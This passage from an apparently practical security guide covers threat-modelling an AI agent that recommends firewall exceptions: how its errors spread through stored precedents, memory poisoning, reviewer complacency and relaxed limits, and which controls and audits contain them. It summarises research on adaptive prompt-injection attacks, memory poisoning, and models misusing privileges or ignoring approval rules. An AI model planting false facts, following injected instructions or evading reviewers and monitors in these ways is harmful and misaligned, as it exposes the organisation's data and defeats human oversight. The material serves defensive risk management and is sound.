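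The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in his essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who recommended the essay on his blog, summarises it as organisations getting away with relaxed safety standards until the attitude becomes part of their culture. He asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection without a headline case of it causing real economic harm. NASA made a similar mistake when it took the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety. But Willison's summary emphasises ignored safety rules more than Vaughan does. In her account, NASA's staff felt sure they had done everything possible because they had followed all the rules.

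At the firewall company, an engineer who reads only the agent's summary before signing off depends on the agent much as NASA's reviewers depended on the project engineers. Most bad exceptions do no visible harm, so each month without an incident seems to confirm that the approvals were sound. An audit for broken rules would find none, because every request went through the agent, the engineer and the deployment script in the right order.

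The comparison is weaker in one respect, because NASA's engineers saw the damage and discussed it, whereas a false approval looks like any other approval, so at first nobody knows there is a deviation to accept. Normalisation in Vaughan's sense begins later, for example when an engineer learns that the inventory is often out of date and keeps signing anyway. The firewall company can also detect problems more easily. It handles 2,000 requests a month and can rerun any of them with different records, whereas NASA had 24 successful launches to learn from before Challenger and could not repeat any of them. Vaughan is also explaining two disasters after the event, so her account doesn't show how often organisations accept an anomaly and turn out to be right.

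### Accepted cases become precedents

Suppose the agent recommends contractor access to a payment server in March because the inventory is out of date, and an engineer approves it. In April another team makes a similar request, and the agent cites the March decision. Somebody corrects the inventory in May, but the archive still holds two approvals that conflict with it. The agent can therefore repeat the error even after its original cause has been fixed.

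*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested how agents use stored cases. One agent wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one planned paths for a self-driving car, and one identified types of attack in network traffic. Each started with an archive of 100 or 180 cases, retrieved the most similar ones for every new task, and followed one of four policies for adding its own work to the archive. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model. The table gives the share of tasks each agent got right.

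| Cases the agent added | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All of them | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model judged good | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that matched the known right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's answer resembled the stored answer. To test whether errors spread this way, Xiong and colleagues had the driving agent retrieve the same cases, but with correct answers in place of its own. This version did better immediately, and its lead grew over time when the agent stored everything or relied on the language model's judgement of what to store.

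The firewall company should expect smaller effects than these. The health records agent was wrong far more often than it was right, so storing everything filled its archive with errors, while the firewall archive might gain one false approval for every 120 decisions. In the network task, the closest to firewall work, storing everything made almost no difference. Most of the company's risk lies in new requests that closely resemble a wrongly approved one. The results also don't support switching the archive off, because storing only correct cases more than doubled the health records agent's accuracy.

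An agent can also store a general rule it has inferred from past cases, such as "contractor access for data migration is low-risk". *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) studied such rules in simulated household tasks, online shopping and school science experiments. The agents went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks, then attempted new tasks with their memory frozen. In all four comparisons, agents did better when they used the inferred guidance once and discarded it than when they kept it. The largest improvement was from 26.7 to 54.7 per cent of tasks completed, and the smallest was from 92.7 to 96.0 per cent. Wang and colleagues were testing their own design, but discarding the guidance helped with both models they compared.

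They also point out that deleting a bad rule doesn't correct the records of work the agent did while following it. The agent can later read those records and infer the same rule again, which they call error reproduction. Their evidence for this step is weaker. In most of six settings, rules derived from an apparently harmful rule were more likely to look harmful themselves, but difficult tasks could have made both the original and derived rules look harmful. Even so, when the firewall company removes a bad precedent, it should also look for later decisions that cited it.

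### A false fact planted in memory

An attacker can start the same loop deliberately. Suppose an intruder submits a request claiming that the security team has confirmed that all servers with names beginning "mig" hold only test data, and the agent saves this to memory as fact. Each month, 40 requests concern those servers, and the company should refuse 10 of them. Without the false fact, the agent would wrongly approve 2 of the 10. If it now approves all 10, that one request adds 8 false approvals a month, or 48 in six months. The attacker doesn't have to repeat the claim, and the false fact stays in memory after the company closes the compromised account. OWASP's list covers this threat under memory and context poisoning, and its example of a fraudulent supplier payment worked the same way.

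In a small test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 wrote matching pairs of correct and deliberately incorrect procedures for 30 tasks in everyday apps, and another model attempted the tasks. It completed 23 per cent with no procedures, 40 per cent with correct ones and 20 per cent with incorrect ones. The drop from 23 to 20 per cent is about one task, so the test is weak evidence of how much harm a false entry does. It also did not cover false facts or effects in later rounds. A false fact could be harder to notice than a wrong procedure, because an app may return an error when the agent takes a wrong step, but the firewall accepts a rule whether or not the server holds payment data.

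The company can prevent the simplest version by not letting a requester's text enter memory directly. The agent may propose a new fact, but software stores it only after checking it against the responsible source, here the security team's register. Each entry should record who supplied it, when somebody last confirmed it and which decisions used it. Without a record of those decisions, the company could delete a false fact and still not know which exceptions to close.

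### Human agreement as a measure of accuracy

Checking whether a recommendation was right takes a lot of work, so a company may count it as right if the engineer signed it. Suppose the engineers overturn only 4 of the month's 20 false approvals. The company counts the other 16 as correct, so its dashboard shows 4 errors in 1,920 recommended approvals, or 0.2 per cent, when the real rate is 1.0 per cent.

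This measure can improve while the agent gets worse. Suppose that after six months, 25 of every 100 bad requests resemble a false approval in the archive. The agent wrongly approves 60 per cent of those and, as before, 20 per cent of the other 75, so there are 30 false approvals a month instead of 20. If the engineers have become used to these cases and overturn only 3, the error rate on the dashboard falls to about 0.16 per cent while the real rate rises to about 1.6 per cent.

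Reviewers may well relax as an agent's record improves. Willison describes doing so in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, an article quoted in *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled*. His rule had been not to commit code he couldn't explain to somebody else. About a year later, he wrote that he no longer reviewed every line, even in production software, because coding agents had become more reliable. This is one developer's experience, and he may be right that the agents are more reliable, but he would have fewer chances to notice if their errors changed.

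The false measure can also affect how much authority the company gives the agent. By the earlier calculation, skipping review makes sense only if more than 99.6 per cent of approvals are right. The agent passes because it scores 99.8 per cent when measured by agreement with reviewers. The company would expect unreviewed approvals to cost about $20,000 a month, but they would actually cost $100,000. The company does need to change something, because reviewers who catch so few errors cost more than they save. But the agent would look good enough on the dashboard to work alone, when the real problem is that the reviewers miss most of its errors.

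Using signed decisions as training data trains the agent to repeat the same mistakes. Only 16 of the 1,916 approved cases have the wrong label, but those 16 are most of the agent's 20 false approvals, and they go into training as correct. Training on agreement also rewards the agent for anything that makes engineers sign, including a confident summary.

### Looser limits after a quiet period

NASA made its tolerance of O-ring erosion official policy. Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* explains that NASA waived its O-ring requirements, making it acceptable to fly with minimal erosion, instead of stopping flights to redesign the joint. In Vaughan's words, staff "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

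After a quiet quarter, the firewall company might extend the usual contractor exception from two weeks to a month, or let the agent escalate fewer cases. But a quarter without a breach is only weak evidence that the agent's approvals are sound. Suppose the average loss of $5,000 per bad exception comes from a 1 per cent chance of a $500,000 breach. If 16 bad exceptions go live each month, or 48 in a quarter, the chance of no breach is 0.99⁴⁸, or about 62 per cent. If the number of bad exceptions doubled, it would still be about 38 per cent.

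Small changes also add up, because people tend to compare each new limit with the last one. Extending a period from two weeks to a month, and later to six weeks, looks modest at each step, but together the extensions triple the original period. The company should record the original limit next to the current one and require a measured error rate before any change. It can also give each looser limit an end date, after which the original limit returns unless somebody presents new evidence. These measures add some administrative work and cause some avoidable delays when nobody renews a sensible change in time.

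### Other systems that reuse the recommendation

Suppose the inventory team fills in blank entries from closed firewall tickets. The agent's summary in one ticket described a server as a test machine, so the inventory now does too. When the next request for that server arrives, both the agent and any engineer who checks will find that the inventory matches the earlier decision, although both records come from the same unverified statement.

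*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) describes the general pattern as a loop in which data feeds a model, the model drives an agent, and the agent's actions create new data. It uses "cross-layer cascade" for a failure that starts in one part of this loop and spreads to others. People can extend the loop too. They may assume that "the AI checked it" when it may not have, according to *Artificial intelligence overreliance* by the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre.

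The remedy is to label every value that originated with the agent and keep the label when another system copies it. Neither the agent nor the engineers should then count a labelled value as independent evidence. This could take a lot of work, because every system that copies the agent's output has to preserve the label. An easier first step is to let only a live scan fill the few fields that affect the outcome of risky cases, such as the field that records what data a server holds.

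### Data drift and changes to the model

Errors can also increase for reasons unrelated to routine. In data drift, the incoming requests change while the agent stays the same, for example because a larger share of them are bad. A vendor's update can change the agent's answers overnight. A fixed set of test requests helps distinguish these causes.

| What changed | Result on the fixed test set | How to confirm it |
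|---|---|---|
| The mix of requests | No change | Compare the types of request from month to month |
| The model | Changes even with the old archive | Run both versions of the model with the same archive |
| The archive or memory | Changes, but returns to normal with the old archive | Run the same version of the model with both archives |
| The engineers | No change in the agent's recommendations | Insert known errors and see how many the engineers catch |

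Suppose the agent wrongly approves 40 of 200 bad test requests in January and 60 in July. The team reruns the test with July's model and instructions but January's archive, and the agent wrongly approves 42. About 18 of the 20 extra errors therefore come from what the agent has stored since January, and the other 2 could be ordinary variation between runs. Clearing the archive would help, but going back to an older model would not. The company can run this comparison only if it has dated copies of the archive, so it should start saving them before it suspects a problem.

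### How much drift anyone has measured

Most evidence from deployment measures how often people approve, not how often they are wrong. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approved a larger share of permission requests in the company's later report than in its earlier one. That is consistent with growing complacency, but the agent may also have become safer. A clearer decline appeared in an experiment where paid testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command over the course of a single session.

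The evidence that agents copy stored errors into later work comes from benchmarks. These experiments don't include engineers who gradually stop objecting or managers who relax a limit, and none follows a wrong recommendation through an organisation until staff treat it as standard practice.

The full loop is therefore an inference from separate findings, supported by a comparison with NASA. The part about stored precedents is the strongest, because a company that saves signed decisions and retrieves the most similar ones is using much the same mechanism Xiong and colleagues tested. A company won't know how fast its errors accumulate until it measures them.

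### Audits

A small random audit of final approvals, the obvious way to measure bad exceptions, can miss them for months. Suppose 16 of the month's 1,916 final approvals are bad and the company rechecks 2 per cent of the total, or 38 cases. The chance that the sample includes at least one bad approval is about 1 − (1 − 38/1,916)¹⁶, or 27 per cent. Over six such months the chance rises to 85 per cent, but by then 96 bad exceptions have passed, and the six audits would include about 2 of them on average.

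Even these figures assume that the auditor recognises a bad exception when she sees one, so each case needs a live scan and a fresh reading of the policy. At an illustrative $50 a case, the monthly audit costs $1,900.

The company will find far more bad approvals if it still audits 38 cases but weights the selection towards risky ones. In the illustrative figures, 18 of the 20 false approvals concerned servers that had recently changed hands. If the 4 that the engineers overturned were all in that group, 14 bad cases remain among its 96 final approvals and 2 among the 1,820 routine ones. An audit of 28 cases from the risky group and 10 from the rest would then have a better than 99 per cent chance of including at least one bad case in the first month, and would include about 4 on average.

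The company should keep some randomly chosen cases in the audit, because it might be wrong about where the risk lies. If 14 bad approvals were in the routine group, the 10 routine audits would have only about a 7 per cent chance of including any of them. To estimate the overall error rate from a weighted audit, the company has to scale each group's result by the size of the group. Otherwise the estimate would be about 11 per cent, the share of audited cases that would be bad, when only 0.8 per cent of all final approvals are.

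When an audit finds a bad approval, the team should search for others with the same cause before it closes the case. If the agent cited a precedent, the team looks for every decision that cited the same one. If a server's entry was wrong, it looks for every open exception that relied on that entry. This search can find many errors that the audit sample missed, which matters more for routine errors than for isolated ones.

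### Outcomes, test sets and expiry dates

An audit covers only a few cases, but software can check some facts in every case. A week after each approval, it could compare the agent's description of the server with a scan from the day of the decision, and check whether the rule on the firewall matched the one the engineer approved. At 50 cents a case, this would cost about $960 a month. The results should replace the engineer's signature as the measure of accuracy and as the label in any training data.

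The company has to define these outcomes so that they don't depend on luck. "The server held no payment data on the day of approval" is a better label than "No breach occurred", because most bad exceptions are never exploited. Relying on the absence of a breach would repeat NASA's mistake. A person still has to judge some errors, such as a misread policy. The company also has to sample refused requests separately, because a wrongly refused request never becomes an exception that the software can check afterwards.

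A fixed test set can cover both kinds of error with, for example, 200 requests the company should refuse and 200 it should approve. Deciding the right answers costs $20,000 at $50 per request. The agent must not be able to read the test set or store anything from the test, or its later results will measure memory as well as judgement. Wang and colleagues took this precaution by freezing their agents' memory during evaluation. The set also goes out of date as servers and policies change. Replacing 100 cases a quarter would cost $5,000, and the company should keep the rest unchanged so it can compare one quarter with the next.

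Precedents should have expiry dates too. If 16 false approvals enter the archive each month and every precedent expires after three months, the archive will hold about 48 false approvals at any time instead of an ever-growing number. The expiry date should be set from the precedent's last independent check, not its last use. Xiong and colleagues found that deleting rarely used records cut the network agent's memory from 1,083 records to 163 and lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. But that rule would keep routine errors, because the agent uses them often.

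In the same study, deleting records that had led to poor results raised the network agent's accuracy from 63.3 to 67.7 per cent when the results were judged against known correct answers. When a language model judged the results, accuracy fell from 60.7 to 53.1 per cent, apparently because the judge sometimes removed good examples. The firewall company should therefore base such deletions on checked outcomes, not on another model's assessment.

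Checking a stored rule once, when it enters memory, may not be enough. In an online shopping test by Wang and colleagues, having GPT-5.5 screen new rules before storage raised the success rate of an agent that relied on stored rules from 38.7 to 46.0 per cent. But when the researchers gave the screened rules permanently to their own agent, which normally discards its guidance after each task, its success rate fell from 56.0 to 44.0 per cent. They tested only one model on one kind of task and could not estimate the uncertainty, so this is a reason for caution more than a general result.

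To renew an expired precedent, the company should have a reviewer decide the old case again without seeing the earlier answer, the agent's justification or the name of the engineer who signed. Otherwise the reviewer may defer to the earlier decision. The reviewer should decide the case twice, first with the facts from the original date and then with today's facts. If the reviewer refuses on the original facts, the precedent was always wrong. If the reviewer approves on the original facts but refuses on today's, the precedent was right at the time but is no longer safe to follow.

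The company can have the agent decide the same cases with its archive switched off. If the agent approves a request only when it can see the earlier approval, its decision rests on the precedent alone, and an engineer should review that request first. Renewing 100 precedents a month at $50 each would cost $5,000. The company should start with those the agent cites most often and let the rest expire. After the initial $20,000 for the test set, these checks and the monthly audit would cost about $9,500 a month. The 16 bad exceptions cost $80,000 a month, so the checks would cover their monthly cost if they prevented two.

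## Choose controls and decide how much authority the agent gets

The firewall company now has a list of ways its agent fails, with a rough estimate of how often most of them happen. It has to decide which failures to deal with first, which controls to pay for, and which decisions the agent may make without human involvement.

### Rank the scenarios

ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. COSO also asks how quickly harm can spread and how hard an error is to detect. The table applies these criteria to four scenarios, with illustrative figures.

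| Scenario | Harm each time | Frequency | Would anyone notice in time? | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outdated inventory entry leads to a false approval | $5,000 on average | 18 a month | Probably not, because the request looks routine | It can close the path but can't recall copied data |
| An intruder's false claim opens a payment server | $500,000, because someone is waiting to use the path | Once in 50 months | Probably not | It can close the path but can't recall copied data |
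| A model update makes the agent approve every bad request | $400,000 a month, from 80 more false approvals | Once in 60 months | Yes, if the company runs its fixed test set every day | It can restore the old model but has to find and close each exception |
| An expired exception stays open | $500 | 10 a month | Yes, if software compares closed tickets with the firewall | Closing the rule usually ends the matter |

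The outdated inventory costs $90,000 a month on average, far more than the intruder ($10,000), the faulty model update (about $6,700) or the expired exceptions ($5,000). The company should still deal with the expired exceptions early, because a simple program can find them. Early detection can also reduce a large loss. If a daily test catches the faulty update after one day instead of a month, the loss falls from $400,000 to about $13,000.

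The common shortcut of multiplying harm by likelihood, each scored from 1 to 5, gives a rare disaster (5 × 1) the same score as a frequent nuisance (1 × 5). More elaborate scores have a similar problem. In Nagaraja and Bahsi's healthcare case study, many attack paths scored about 7.5 out of 10, including prompt injection and faults in the software that coordinates the agent's tasks, even though the two need different defences. Nagaraja and Bahsi warn that equal scores do not mean equal risks.

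### When a single likelihood misleads

The intruder figure of "once in 50 months" is a guess about normal conditions, and one persistent intruder could make it wrong within a week. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, put malicious instructions into web pages that agents read during a task. Most of the instructions had appeared on real websites. They worked on only a few per cent of tasks in their original wording. When a program revised each failed attempt using feedback from the target agent, the attacks' average success rate across agents rose to 78.8 per cent.

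A low success rate also offers little protection when attackers can easily try again. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Between 0.5 and 8.5 per cent of attempts succeeded, depending on the model, for a total of 8,648 successful attacks. The company should therefore record an attack's chance of success per attempt, how many attempts its system allows, and how much an attacker can learn from each refusal.

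A limit on attempts works only if it covers every way of trying again. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related mistake that lets agents repeat the same steps without end. It reports 68 confirmed failures of this kind in 47 software projects, and explains that developers may leave out a limit or place it outside the loop it should stop. An intruder can switch accounts, so the firewall company should count refusals per server.

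Likelihood is also a misleading measure when copies of an agent can fail together. Suppose ten offices each run a copy, and each copy has a 1 per cent chance a month of opening a payment server. The company should expect one failure every ten months on average, whether or not the copies fail independently. But if one shared flaw causes every failure, all ten copies fail together in 1 month out of 100, whereas ten independent failures in the same month are practically impossible. A company that could survive one breach but not ten needs to know whether its copies could fail together.

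Models from different developers can share errors too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions with known answers. The correlation between any two models' errors was 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) notes that models may agree partly because some questions are hard for all of them. That affects how researchers should explain the correlation, but the firewall company loses the same amount whether its agents share a flaw or find the same request hard.

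### Six controls, from least to most trust in the model

The table starts with the controls that leave the least to the model's judgement. The four failures are overconfident errors, unsafe rationales, missing context and bad recommendations that have become routine.

| Control | Example | Effect on the four failures | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the permission | The agent cannot write firewall rules | Stops all four from changing the firewall directly, but not through a person who accepts bad advice | Someone or something else has to make the change |
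| Enforce a fixed rule outside the model | The deployment script rejects paths to servers that hold payment data | Stops all four in the cases it covers, if it reads live data | It blocks some sound requests |
| Require named evidence | No approval without a recent scan of the server | Stops missing context, and unsafe rationales that rest on a claim software can check | Links to data sources, and delays when one fails |
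| Make the action reversible or delayed | Exceptions close automatically, and a few wait for a scan before opening | Limits the harm from all four and gives other checks time to work | Projects wait |
| Escalate selected cases | An engineer reviews the 200 riskiest approvals | Catches some errors of each kind, but probably fewest of the routine ones | $20 a case |
| Monitor | Software checks each rule after approval | Finds routine errors that reviewers no longer question, but only after they take effect | Running the checks and investigating false alarms |

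**Permissions.** Under the principle of least privilege, the agent gets only the access its task requires. Relying on the agent not to use extra access is risky. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026), carefully crafted attacks led four models to misuse their privileges in an average of 90.6 per cent of cases when the models decided step by step, and 79.1 per cent when they planned first. Rates were much lower in the public competition, where an attacker also had to conceal the attack to succeed.

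Training can make an agent more restrained. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that a trained model completed tasks safely 34 percentage points more often than the untrained version given the same rules. But the paper also states that training cannot provide the guarantees of a permission gate.

The minimum access an agent needs can be hard to work out. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that a language model, unlike a conventional program, can perform many different functions, and that nobody has solved how to write the right policy for one. The firewall agent is an easy case because its job is narrow. If it later makes changes itself, the agencies would advise issuing it a credential only when a high-impact action requires one, and never letting it alter its own privileges.

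**Fixed rules.** The consultancy Thoughtworks says that telling a model not to reveal card numbers is "a wish, not a control". *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested this kind of instruction by telling three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. The models still permitted 78.1 per cent of dangerous operations, and one treated a bare "please execute this" as approval.

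Jing then put a fixed policy gate and a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach, between the agent and the operating system. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 98.3 to 7.7 per cent. Much of this drop came from the sandbox, since an otherwise identical version without one let through 30.8 per cent. The full system also blocked 11.1 per cent of legitimate tasks. Jing designed the system being tested and partly simulated the sandbox. Rerunning 66 attacks on the real sandbox gave almost the same overall success rate, but the results for individual attacks often differed.

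The tests also exposed faults that Jing's design reviews had missed. One early version checked only the description of an action, so an attacker could get approval, swap the file and run something else. Another let an attacker reuse an old approval. The firewall company's script should therefore accept each approval only once, and only for the exact rule the engineer saw.

Rules outside the model can hold even when an attacker controls the model completely. *Bounded Agents* (2026) simulated this by inserting malicious commands directly into the agent's work, and 18 attacks succeeded across 609 test cases. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026), a hand-written policy that was given only the proposed action and the permissions involved let through no unsafe actions. But it had a false-positive rate of 46.3 per cent during one kind of attack, so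 it stopped a lot of legitimate work. The researchers add that their result does not prove the policy itself correct. For example, a firewall rule that protects payment data could work perfectly and still leave medical records exposed.

**Evidence.** COSO recommends requiring citations for important AI outputs. A citation helps a reviewer, but the agent can misread the source or cite an old version of it. Where possible, the company should instead rely on the software block that triggers when facts are missing or outdated.

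**Reversal and delay.** If a nightly scan finds a bad exception and closes it after one day instead of fourteen, and harm is equally likely on each day, the average loss falls from $5,000 to about $360. Reversal after a day would not help against an intruder who copies the data in the first hour, so exceptions for the most sensitive servers should open only after the scan. Delay is too expensive to use everywhere. Holding the 200 riskiest approvals for a day would cost $20,000 at an illustrative $100 each, while reviewing them costs $4,000.

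**Escalation.** ASD's ACSC and its partners say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. The firewall company can select cases for human approval using facts that software can read, such as a recent change of owner or a long access period, so that an overconfident agent cannot keep its worst errors from reaching the engineers.

Nagaraja and Bahsi give human approval the highest of their four cost levels because it requires staff and continuing work. Their method rates an attack path by its hardest stage, so in their prompt-injection example, adding human approval after strengthening every entry point did not lower the path's score further. They still recommend human approval as a last resort for high-impact actions. They also found that strengthening only one entry point helped little, because an attacker can use the easiest one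 that remains.

**Monitoring.** Alerts and logs can shorten the time an attacker has, but they do not make any single attack harder, so Nagaraja and Bahsi leave them out of that score. False alarms are a drawback. When Chen and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to look for malicious instructions, it wrongly flagged between 13.8 and 15.1 per cent of clean web pages, depending on the page format. A small detector they trained for the purpose wrongly flagged between 1.4 and 7.4 per cent. If the same rates applied to the firewall company's 1,900 sound requests, GPT-6 Astra would raise at least 262 false alarms a month and the small detector between about 26 and 141.

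The company also has to check that its log is complete. In Jing's tests, the log silently lost 9.7 per cent of records when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31.3 per cent when eight did.

### Combine the controls

The company decides to start with the fixed rule for payment servers, including its exception for open incidents. The deployment script applies the rule using a scan from the past 24 hours. In the illustrative figures, the rule blocks 12 of the 20 false approvals, all of them for servers that recently changed owners.

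Engineers then review the 200 riskiest of the remaining approvals, which include 6 of the other 8 false ones. They catch 60 per cent of those 6, or 3.6 on average, so about 4.4 false approvals go live each month. The table compares this plan with the alternatives, assuming the same 60 per cent catch rate for each.

| Plan | False approvals that go live | Loss | Cost of review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
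| No controls | 20 | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Review every approval | 8 | $40,000 | $38,400 | $78,400 |
| Review the 200 riskiest | 9.2 | $46,000 | $4,000 | $50,000 |
| Fixed rule only | 8 | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| Fixed rule, then review the 200 riskiest | 4.4 | $22,000 | $4,000 | $26,000 |
| Fixed rule, then review everything left | 3.2 | $16,000 | $38,160 | $54,160 |

The fixed rule also makes the company less dependent on its reviewers. If they catch only 20 per cent of errors, the plan with both controls costs $38,000 a month, compared with $86,000 for reviewing the 200 riskiest without the rule.

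These totals leave out the cost of sound requests that the rule blocks by mistake. With the targeted review in place, adding the rule saves $24,000 a month. If each wrongly blocked request costs $100 in delay, 240 a month would cancel the saving. A rule that blocked 11.1 per cent of sound requests, as Jing's system did with legitimate tasks, would block about 211 and reduce the saving to about $2,900. The company should therefore test the rule on past requests before switching it on.

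The cheapest plan also leaves 1,708 approvals a month that no engineer reviews. The agent is the approver for these, even if its official role is still adviser. With 2 false approvals among them, the expected loss is about $5.85 per approval, less than the $20 cost of a review. But the company can rely on this estimate only after it has measured the error rate among these unreviewed approvals.

### Automatic approval: two positions

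In one of COSO's examples, an agent with this kind of authority matches accounting records and posts a match automatically only if its confidence is above a validated threshold and no policy exception applies. Everything else goes to a person, with enough context to review it. Changing the threshold requires approval from several people, logged evidence, a sample check afterwards and regular monitoring.

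ASD's ACSC and its partners would limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They want a human to approve actions where an error could have serious consequences, such as network egress (traffic leaving an organisation's network). A firewall exception that lets a contractor copy data out is similar to that example.

COSO's approach makes sense for matching records because the volume is high, the agent has two records to compare, and an accountant can usually reverse a wrong entry. Reviewing every match would leave less time for the doubtful ones. The agencies have good reasons for caution too. They argue that methods for evaluating agents are still immature, and that organisations should plan for unexpected behaviour and prioritise reversibility over efficiency. An attacker also has more to gain from a firewall exception than from most accounting matches.

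The two positions partly overlap, since posting small, routine matches could count as a low-risk task. A harder conflict is over who decides which cases a person sees. In COSO's example, people set the threshold, but if the confidence score comes from the model, the model's output determines which cases fall below it. The firewall company can avoid this by first defining which requests are eligible for automatic approval, using facts that software can verify. An eligible request can then still go to a person if the agent's confidence is low, but no level of confidence can make an ineligible request eligible.

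Suppose the company allows automatic approval only when the exception opens one port for at most seven days and a live scan shows no personal or payment data on the server. A false approval in this class costs $200. Under the earlier threshold formula, skipping a $20 review saves money if more than 90 per cent of approvals are right. A random sample of 29 approvals with no errors would show this with 95 per cent confidence. If a false approval cost $5,000 instead, the company would need a sample of about 750 with no errors, or nearly 1,200 with one error. A low-risk class therefore needs far less evidence, which supports the agencies' advice to start with such classes.

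Wider authority could be justified if the company has that evidence for the new class, can limit the loss from any single error, and can reverse an action before it causes serious harm. The agent must also have passed the tests that include persuasive justifications and missing facts. Until the company has checked enough of the 1,708 approvals, the engineers should keep reviewing all of them, and the $26,000 plan is only a target.

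### Grant, widen and withdraw authority

The agencies recommend introducing agents in phases, with more access and autonomy at each one. The company could use four stages.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Required before it starts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | Make recommendations that engineers do not see | A map of its inputs and permissions | Access that the map does not show |
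| Adviser | Recommend, while an engineer decides | Results from all four failure tests, and reviewers who catch enough inserted errors | Reviewers' catch rate falls too low for review to pay |
| Approver for one class | Approve requests in that class | An error rate below the limit for the class | Three false approvals in 500 checks, or any path to payment data |
| Executor for that class | Write the firewall rule itself | 300 test changes in a row that match the approved rule, and a successful practice reversal | Any live rule that differs from the approved one |

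The executor needs its own test, because an agent that passes the test for approvals may still carry out approved actions incorrectly. The test needs to be long enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that the executor's error rate is below 1 per cent.

The company should choose the withdrawal limits in advance and work out how often they would give the wrong result. If the true rate of false approvals is 0.1 per cent, the limit of three in 500 would end the agent's authority needlessly in about 1 month in 70. If the rate rises to 1 per cent, there is about an 88 per cent chance that the company would withdraw the agent's authority in the first month. In one of COSO's examples, a forecasting model has to miss its tolerance in two consecutive periods before the organisation retrains it or restores an earlier version. A similar rule would make needless withdrawals very rare at the firewall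 company, but would let a faulty agent approve requests for at least another month.

Software should enforce the withdrawal by sending the affected requests back to engineers, because a manager under pressure to clear a backlog might otherwise wait for one more month of data. COSO also recommends that the people who configure an AI system not approve its outputs. At the firewall company, the team that benefits from fewer escalations should not be able to raise the agent's limits on its own.

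### Changes that require a new test

COSO wants organisations to reassess risk before significant changes affect their operations, including changes made by vendors. Organisations don't have to repeat every test each time.

| What changes | What could go wrong | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Any of the agent's behaviour | All four failures, with the old and new versions side by side |
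| Prompt | The agent follows a target instead of the policy | Persuasive justifications, leading questions and unnecessary refusals |
| Tool | The agent gains access, or misreads a result | Permissions, error messages and false reports of completion |
| Data source | A fact disappears or changes meaning | Missing, vague and outdated facts |
| Threshold | More bad requests pass without review | The error rate among newly eligible requests, before and after the change |

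The team should run each case several times with both versions and compare how often each version gives the wrong answer. In Jing's tests, repeated runs of the same case agreed only 49 to 71 per cent of the time, even with the models' randomness setting at zero.

The company should require its vendor to announce changes, and also check for unannounced ones. Every morning, it could run 20 test requests that the agent normally answers the same way each time. If an update has an independent 10 per cent chance of changing each answer, there is about an 88 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 will change. After any change on the list, the agent should go back to advising only until it passes the relevant tests.

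### Use CAST to learn from incidents

Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST) is a method for finding out why an organisation's controls failed to prevent a loss. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend it for investigating security incidents. It uses the same kind of control diagram as STPA.

An investigation has five steps:

1. Describe the loss, the limits that should have prevented it, and the events that led to it, without assigning blame.
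2. Draw the controls that existed at the time, including who could act and what feedback they received.
3. For each person or component, work out what it did, what it should have done, and why its action made sense given the information and pressures at the time.
4. Look for problems that affected several parts of the system, such as poor communication, conflicting targets or gradual changes.
5. Recommend improvements, assign them to people and check later whether they worked.

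Suppose an attacker uses an approved exception to copy payment records. After a quick review, reviewers might conclude that the engineer should have checked the server, and send her on a course. Investigators using CAST would also ask why the fixed rule failed, and might find that the scan had stopped working three days earlier without triggering an alert. Each finding then leads to a change in the threat model.

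| Finding | Change to the threat model |
|---|---|
| The scan stopped without an alert, and the script used an old result | Add an alert to the map, and make the script reject old scans |
| The inventory team did not know that the agent used its data | Record the dependency, and tell the firewall team when servers change |
| The engineer had five minutes and saw only the agent's summary | Show her the live scan, and measure again how many inserted errors she catches |
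| Managers had raised the target for requests settled without escalation | Treat changes to the target as changes to the prompt, which require a new test |

The company should also revise its estimate of the scenario's frequency, because a control it had counted on was not working. It can turn the incident into a test case by reproducing the failed scan and old inventory entry in a copy of the system.

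CAST depends on good records. An investigator can ask the engineer what she knew, but an agent's explanation after the event may be plausible and made up, as it could have been in the PocketOS case. The logs need to record what the agent read, which version of it ran and what the engineer saw. Hindsight can also make a warning look clearer than it was, and a full investigation takes time. The company can investigate before a breach happens, because the fixed rule blocks 12 false approvals a month. Studying one or two of them would show how a bad request got as far as the rule.

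### A completed threat-model entry

COSO's sample inventory entry for an AI tool lists its owner, purpose, data sources, model and importance. A threat-model entry also has to state what can go wrong and how much risk remains after the controls. The firewall company's entry for the outdated inventory covers 18 of the 20 false approvals, and the other 2 need their own entries. All the details are illustrative.

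| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | The agent recommends access to a sensitive server that the inventory describes as harmless |
| Cause | Teams move data without updating the inventory, and the agent relies on the old entry |
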